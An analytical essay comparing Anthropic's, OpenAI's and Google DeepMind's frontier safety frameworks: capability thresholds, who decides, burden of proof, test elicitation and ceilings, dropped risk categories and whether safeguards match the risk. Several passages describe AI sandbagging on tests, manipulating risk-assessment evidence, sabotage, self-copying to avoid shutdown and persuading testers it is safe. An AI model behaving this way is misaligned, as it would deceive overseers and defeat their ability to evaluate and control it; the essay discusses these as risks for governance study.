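In Anthropic's first policy, an AI Safety Level described both a class of models and the safeguards they needed. From October 2024 the levels described only the safeguards, and Anthropic listed its capability thresholds separately, which let it match the safeguards more closely to the danger. Under version 2.2, a model that could help a beginner with a weapon needed the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. A model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher needed only the security standard, plus a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

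In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each new level in advance, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. Version 3.4 of its policy keeps the ASL labels only for existing protections. For future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. In 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

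OpenAI's High threshold covers capabilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, while its Critical threshold covers those that create unprecedented dangers. OpenAI warns that the most serious kind of new biological threat could kill millions and that society would have few defences. Safeguards at release would come too late if someone inside the company, or the model itself, could cause such a disaster during development. When OpenAI published these rules in April 2025, it had not specified any safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, so further development of a model that reached the threshold would have had to wait for them.

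OpenAI expected to revise the framework before that happened. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model, in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was still using both labels in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document that explains how its practices fit Californian and European law and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

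The requirements for Google DeepMind's critical levels are closer to those for High than to those for Critical. A model that reaches the level for chemical and biological weapons needs a safety case before a general release, but the company can keep developing it and using it internally without the misuse safeguards. Google DeepMind believes that background checks and access limits are enough to stop its own staff from misusing the model. Since April 2026 the company has also had "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, which require an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

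METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development plans in the policies of eight companies, including these three.

### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, the dangers and the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They must send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and the trust must approve the report.

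At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on one report about the model's capabilities and another about its safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members. That same person makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, so it has more power than the group, which has studied the evidence most closely. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and does not identify its members.

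In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it. Written reports make it easier for a board, an employee or a court to find out later what those people knew, but do not make their decision independent.

### The weapons threshold as an operational rule

As set out earlier, an operational rule specifies who must act, on what observation, what they must do, by when, and who checks. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy clearly specifies who must act. Anthropic must act, its Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of implementation, and the policy identifies who makes the final decision.

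The observation is only partly specified. "Basic technical backgrounds" is fairly clear, but two competent testers could disagree about whether the same results show that a model helps "significantly". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations that will decide such questions. A company could settle more of this in advance by publishing a test and a score, but the test might later prove to be poor.

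Anthropic's obligation is more definite, because its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first version it used, which someone with access to both versions could check. Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

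Anthropic's threshold sets no deadline for safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain the protections it already has, which implies that a dangerous new model should have them from its first day in use. OpenAI's High threshold is clearer because it requires safeguards to be in place before release. Anthropic must, however, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

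Checking is the weakest part. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its safeguards work. The policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a beginner make a weapon would not by itself require one, although the trust can request a review at any time. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

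An outsider could therefore show that Anthropic had failed to publish a Risk Report on time. To show that Anthropic had misjudged whether a model reached the weapons threshold, they would need to test the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic decides who can do that.

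## Do company policies leave the upper limit of capability open?

Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become. A company can rely on such an assumption without stating it. It might have no plan for models above a certain capability level, or treat an ability as absent because nobody has demonstrated it. Its tests might be too easy to measure a very capable model, or it might not test for some dangerous ability.

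The principle is about future AI, while a company tests the model it already has. But a test result also serves as a forecast, because the company relies on it until the next round of tests, and users may find ways to get more out of the model in the meantime. The next model may also surprise its developer. In its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic asked readers to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed.

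### Levels without safeguards

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. For ASL-4, it promised only to define the capabilities and warning signs before training a model that needed ASL-3, and it left the entry for ASL-5 and above as an ellipsis. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic warned that these guesses would probably differ greatly from the final version.

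An undefined level may leave the upper limit open or merely postpone the problem, depending on what the company must do when a model reaches it. Under the first policy, if Anthropic found that a model was close to an undefined level, it could not resume training until it had defined the level and put the required protections in place. If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. These rules applied however capable the model turned out to be, so Anthropic did not need to know in 2023 what an ASL-4 model would look like. Similarly, OpenAI must halt development at its Critical thresholds until it has specified adequate safeguards.

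An undefined level with a rule to stop is therefore consistent with principle 19, but only while the rule remains in force. Anthropic dropped its promise to define levels in advance in March 2025. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that the requirements it had envisaged for the higher levels might be impossible for a single company to meet. Its example was protection against top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers, which RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

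The most demanding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it will not make anyone, including a group backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also argue that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Because the argument has to be about the actual model, the recommendation covers models far above the threshold as well as those that have just reached it.

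However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The first policy contained almost nothing about the highest capability levels but required Anthropic to stop before reaching them. The current policy describes much more clearly what safety would involve at those levels, but Anthropic could proceed without achieving it.

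Anthropic says it leaves out detailed tests and safeguards because AI is changing too quickly. When it wrote the first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. They can now browse the web, run code and operate computers, so a list of safeguards written for chat would have missed much of the danger. Rules written early can also be too strict. The first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that succeeded at least half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this level of ability did not need ASL-3 safeguards and made it a trigger for further testing instead.

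Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, they want companies to specify safeguards beforehand. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later, so outsiders can't judge a plan until the danger has arrived.

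Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different kinds of detail. A company can decide years ahead which attackers its security must withstand, even if it cannot yet say which software will keep them out. Anthropic does some of this in version 3.4, where it says that its most demanding threshold would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. That gives outsiders something to check without tying the company to particular security technology. A company that postpones even this decision will have to make it when the delay is already holding up a valuable model.

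### The burden of proof

Tests often leave doubt about whether a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose testers are 30% confident that a model has reached a threshold. A company that presumes the ability absent until someone demonstrates it will release the model without extra safeguards, while a company that presumes it present until testers rule it out will add them, because 30% is far too high to rule it out.

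OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) is closer to the first approach. If a model scores below the levels OpenAI set in advance on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical and recommend no further action. Some models need no tests, because the framework applies only to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI has not already dealt with.

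This saves effort on models that are obviously harmless, but it lets the company decide which models those are. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. In Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful recent models.

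Anthropic moved to the second approach in October 2024. Its earlier policy relied on tests specified in advance. The new policy required evidence that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Anthropic made the change because fixed tests could miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new policy matches principle 19 better, since Anthropic could no longer assume limits on a model's capability without evidence.

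The change soon had a practical effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4. OpenAI made a similar decision in July, though its framework was worded differently. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks, as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, OpenAI had judged that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach High in any category.

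In 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either, because answering test questions is not the same as making a weapon. Anthropic then supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and the trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

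Precaution protects the public during such a period, but it does little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would help convince governments and other companies to act. But it could say only that its models might have reached one, which it admits is a weak case for action by the rest of the industry.

These decisions also required relatively little sacrifice. Anthropic says that it put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. If a company has the safeguards ready, treating a model as dangerous when its capabilities are uncertain may mean blocking some conversations and tightening security. At OpenAI's Critical level, the same caution could stop the company's most important project. The precautionary cases of 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when caution requires a large sacrifice. That situation became more than hypothetical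 when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity.

It can become hard to prove that a model is below a capability threshold, as Anthropic found with automated AI research. Its older policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic did not rely on these assessments alone. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the company's work, for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

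For a model that reached the threshold, the rule would have required a written argument about much the same risk. Anthropic therefore did much of what the rule required while maintaining that the rule did not apply. This was a sensible response to doubt, but it also spared Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached an important threshold, and outsiders could not tell how close the judgement had been.

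Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research, and the burden of proof now differs between dangers. Anthropic will consider the threshold for automating all its research met "if we determine" that a model can do the work or that progress has sped up enough, so the ability counts as absent until Anthropic finds it. The sabotage threshold applies once it is merely plausible that AI systems could do irreversible damage. The developer should then argue that they will not, at first mainly by showing that they are not capable enough. This approach is more cautious, and the developer starts making the argument while it is still fairly simple.

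### Tests that understate a model

To rule out an ability, a company needs an upper bound on what its model can do, but a test directly provides only a lower bound. Small changes in method can raise that lower bound a great deal. If a model solves a difficult laboratory problem in 10% of attempts, and the tester keeps the best of ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out this technique or had not prompted the model to reason step by step, both basic elicitation methods at the time. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps.

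OpenAI accepts that its test results are only a lower bound and says it takes the uncertainty into account. AI Lab Watch replies that the point of these tests is to find an upper bound. It suggests adding a safety buffer, which is a cautious estimate of how much better the model would do with better elicitation. For example, if a model scores 60 and better elicitation might add 15 points, the company would treat the score as 75. If the threshold were 70, the company would then need safeguards, even though the model has never scored that high. OpenAI's framework does not specify such a buffer.

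AI Lab Watch also criticises OpenAI's record on elicitation. It says OpenAI ignored a promise in its 2023 framework to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 framework calls for tailoring the tests to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" and objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

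Anthropic's first policy defined its sixfold buffer in terms of effective compute. The company would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and it designed the tests to give a warning while the danger was still a sixfold increase away. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units. The tests should then give a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, just below the warning level, and next tests it at 396. The second test triggers the warning well short of 600, so Anthropic has time to stop.

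But the calculation works only if the testers know what score at 100 units predicts danger at 600. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain "were not explicitly designed" to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but thought it might need more exact predictions later. If an ability appeared suddenly at 200 units, a model could acquire it between two tests without warning. A buffer therefore depends on an assumption about how much more capable a model can become in one step, which principle 19 gives the company a reason to keep checking.

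Other tests are too easy for the best models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's test were that long, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that test.

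Five tasks are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds only 55% of the time on tasks of that length would still complete all five about once in 20 tries, so a perfect score cannot reliably distinguish it from a model that almost never fails. A perfect score also doesn't show whether the model could finish a project that takes a person a month. METR reported "at least" 16 hours to avoid implying that the model could do no more than its test could measure.

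A test with a ceiling is still useful for a threshold below the ceiling. For example, 16-hour tasks may be enough to test whether a model can do a day's work without help. But they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold set at a month's work, and they cannot show how far above a lower threshold it is. The company needs to know this when it chooses safeguards, because protections that work for a model slightly above the threshold might fail for one far beyond it.

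A company can watch for the effects of an ability instead of testing for it. These effects have no upper limit, but they may appear late. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calculated that a company waiting for this sign would train about three more generations, over about three months, before recognising it. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. Another of its signs, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, should come earlier, but someone has to be able to test for that.

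Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration applies when the company sees the rate of progress double, or expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two ninefold increases in one year, or 81-fold growth. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.

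A capable model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned ASL-4 model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might hide its abilities during some tests. OpenAI suggests that testers either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. Anthropic now adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence. Low scores would then be least reliable for the models whose limits matter most.

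### Abilities missing from the list

All these methods apply only to abilities a company has decided to examine. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and the ability to act without human help. A model would be rated Critical if it could produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and, according to Goldman and Kahn, said it would stop assessing models for this risk before release.

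OpenAI reasoned that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead deal with the risk by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

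An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found the removal reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. AI Lab Watch also agreed with the removal but remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

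Oren Etzioni, who had proposed AI guardians years earlier, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, said that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children or people under authoritarian governments. She is partly objecting to the framework's purpose, since OpenAI deliberately limits it to very large-scale harm.

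Mowshowitz accepts that purpose but still thinks persuasion belongs on the list. The only criterion he found that might exclude it was that a harm must be immediate or irreparable. He replies that people may be unable to undo the effects of a very persuasive AI because it will have persuaded them not to try. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince its testers that it was not Critical. He thinks OpenAI was considering ordinary, reversible persuasion and assumed the danger would stay that way.

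His argument is a strong case against the decision to stop testing, but a weaker reason to expect such a model soon. Investigating misuse after release works well for propaganda, because investigators can find and close the accounts responsible, but if a model could talk almost anyone into almost anything, millions of people might be using it before investigators found out. Principle 19 doesn't require OpenAI to expect such a model, and a regular test, even a rough one, would mean OpenAI didn't have to assume it away.

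OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a suitable place for such a test. It introduced Research Categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet all the criteria for tracking. These include a model's ability to act independently for long periods, undermine safeguards, and survive and copy itself without human help, but not its ability to persuade. OpenAI promises to study the danger in each category and work on ways to measure it.

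Even for the abilities that company policies cover, the consequences are uncertain. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, distinguish what a framework requires from what it only encourages or allows. OpenAI lists only "potential" responses for its Research Categories, and AI Lab Watch could not tell when or whether the company would measure these abilities. Mowshowitz thought that independence and self-copying were developing too fast to wait. He considered it hopeless to defend only against dangers that someone can already describe in detail.

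Anthropic took a similar approach in version 2.2 of its policy, which separately listed capabilities that needed more investigation, including help with cyberattacks. These might require stronger safeguards, but Anthropic had not yet decided where to set the thresholds. Such a list lets a company acknowledge its concern about a capability before it knows how to measure the danger. But without a deadline for the investigation, a capability can stay on the list indefinitely.

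Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Yet OpenAI's preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic can still assess the danger in its Risk Reports, because the four listed threats are only the minimum they must cover. Anthropic must also explain how it chose which threats to include.

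A company can look for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of, but it cannot set thresholds for them in advance. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", which the company later removed along with the persuasion category. Mowshowitz regretted this because OpenAI would now have to identify a danger before adding it. AI Lab Watch welcomed the removal, saying that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

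Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on written commitments to look for unknown risks. The study covered only published frameworks, so some companies may do more in practice than they promise. One way to look for unknown risks is open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a particular danger in mind. A company could give a group of outside specialists several weeks with each new model before release and require a written response to any dangerous ability they report. The specialists would miss some dangers, but the company would no longer be testing only for those it already expected.

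## Are the safeguards commensurate with the risk?

A company can find every dangerous ability a model has and still apply safeguards that are too weak. Principles 20 and 21 both call for a "commensurate" response. OpenAI uses the same word in a footnote to its 2025 framework, explaining that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". But expected impact depends on probability as well as magnitude. To judge whether a company's safeguards are proportionate, an outsider would need to know what probability of catastrophe the company is prepared to accept.

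### What the frameworks leave out

None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. The team, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored each company's framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

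| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | 21% |

Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent. Meta lists outcomes such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. None of them specifies how probable such an outcome may be. NVIDIA does multiply likelihood by severity and by how observable a hazard is, but Stelling and colleagues found no connection between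 its formula and any particular scenario.

Suppose a company's safeguards leave a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. The attack would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but the definition doesn't include a limit on how likely such harm can be. Under HSE's limit of one in 5,000 for major industrial accidents, the risk would be five times too high.

The safeguards have a similar gap. No company had set a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Protection against loss of control was weakest, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped would help. Those descriptions may honestly reflect an unsolved problem, but they are not commensurate with a danger that some researchers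 rank among the most severe.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and they call the standard aspirational. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. That is three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

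Because the study covers only published frameworks, a careful company can score lower than a careless one that has a more detailed document. In July 2025, for example, xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised. Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework on tests of hacking ability, and the final version, published the following month, omitted them. Companies also earn credit for thresholds set too high to flag any danger. SaferAI had helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

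Other raters have ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also places Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch and the Index both include evidence beyond the frameworks, such as published safety research. The order of the companies therefore depends a good deal on whether a rater gives credit for promises or for other work, but the probability is missing from the documents however they are scored.

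### Different thresholds for the same danger

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concludes that companies have set their capability thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. The thresholds would at least be comparable if companies had first decided how much risk to accept and worked from there. The companies' frameworks are similar at a general level but differ in their wording. METR found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published policies and some form of accountability in all 12.

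In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold describes a result, namely enough help with serious attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind has no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical threshold, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold at all. Companies also rely on private tests, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues worry that this lets a company weaken its threshold while claiming to keep the same promises as its competitors, who then feel pressure to follow.

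Their remedy is to translate each threshold into expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempted attacks × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind each year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model that anyone can use raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model has added $200 million. The method then adjusts for how the company releases the model. If only vetted users had access, the added harm might fall to a tenth, or $20 million. If the company published the weights, so that anyone could remove the safeguards, the added harm might triple to $600 million. The added harm therefore varies by a factor of 30 across releases of the same model.

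The method is much better developed than the evidence for it. One recent estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A 5% increase would be $25 billion using the worldwide estimate and $0.8 billion using the reported losses. Anterola and colleagues treat the reported losses as a lower bound and call their own values for attack volumes and success rates illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. They had more success with automated AI research, where they use the observed speed of AI progress instead of expected harm and believe one common minimum could cover all three companies' wording.

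### Anthropic's change of standard

Anthropic changed its standard for judging its own safeguards in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the previous policy as a commitment to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic uses the industry recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but it does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

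Anthropic's commitment was already conditional before version 3.0. Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The next major version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Version 3.0 changed the starting point from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if its rivals had none, to weaker ones, which it strengthens if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

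The row on new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 shows how far apart the two standards can be. The threshold covers AI that can replace the rare expertise needed to develop such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Using the model instead, the team could design and use a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

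Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that neither using a model nor stealing it would make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards should be strong enough that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past them reliably. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 of RAND's five-level scale. Williams and Freund explain that this level would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers.

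Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. But Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop beginners from getting help with known weapons, and judged that its security did not have to cover sophisticated insiders. If a model could help someone build such a new weapon, a single theft of the model could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

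By Anthropic's own account, then, a commensurate response to this danger would be stronger than the one it promises. Outsiders can hold Anthropic only to ASL-3, though it may do more and has set itself the goal of ambitious research projects on security. Williams and Freund also stress that version 3.0 removed no safeguard already in use.

### The argument over the change

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. This could leave the world less safe. It is a collective action problem, in which each participant has a reason to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic said in February that the situation had not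 yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, would have wanted much of the change even without competitors. He thinks a company works hardest towards a safety goal that is ambitious but achievable. The old policy had motivated Anthropic in this way to block jailbreaks, which required co-operation from many teams with other priorities. The requirements for more capable models were so far out of reach that they no longer encouraged useful work. He saw no way to protect the weights from state hackers within about two years without pausing development or slowing it so much that the effect would be similar.

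Karnofsky also believes the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. If its staff declared that a model had reached one of the highest thresholds, the company might have to stop, so they had a strong incentive to find that it had not. He says he felt this pressure, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. He was defending his own policy, but his account also gives outsiders a reason to distrust risk assessments made under the old rules, which is against the company's interest.

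Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise to pause and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third, and they value the new Risk Reports because no other leading company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

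Even so, their concerns are substantial. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable while defending the model's release will not have the same effect. Other companies may drop their promises without adding anything in return. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe the old promise was firmer than it was. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports.

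Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation does not look likely. He also doubts that a pause would work as a warning while the evidence remains ambiguous, and fears that people would see it as a false alarm.

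Much of the disagreement is about what a pause would achieve, which nobody has tested. Karnofsky argues persuasively that an impossible target does little to improve security, but that doesn't make the achievable target proportionate to the danger. As Soares argued about principle 21, a developer that cannot make a model safe can still choose not to build it. Anthropic rejects a binding commitment to that choice because of what it expects its competitors to do, so its case depends on how much difference one developer makes.

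### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI has had its own version of the exception since April 2025, when it said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) reproduces the full statement, which includes four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm "rigorously" that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

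Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly is useful, because a company could otherwise lower its standards without anyone noticing. The other conditions are weaker than they look. One permits an increase in overall risk that isn't "meaningful", and OpenAI decides what is meaningful. The Decoder omitted this qualification when it summarised the condition as a requirement that overall risk must not increase. "More protective" presumably means more protective than the rival, which is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards.

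OpenAI and Anthropic both let their safeguards depend on what competitors do, but in different ways. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless a rival's release gives it a reason to lower them. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' protection, and to delay its most capable models until it can, but only if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make a convincing case for safety. A single competitor that can't make that case therefore releases Anthropic from the promise. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay a model to do so.

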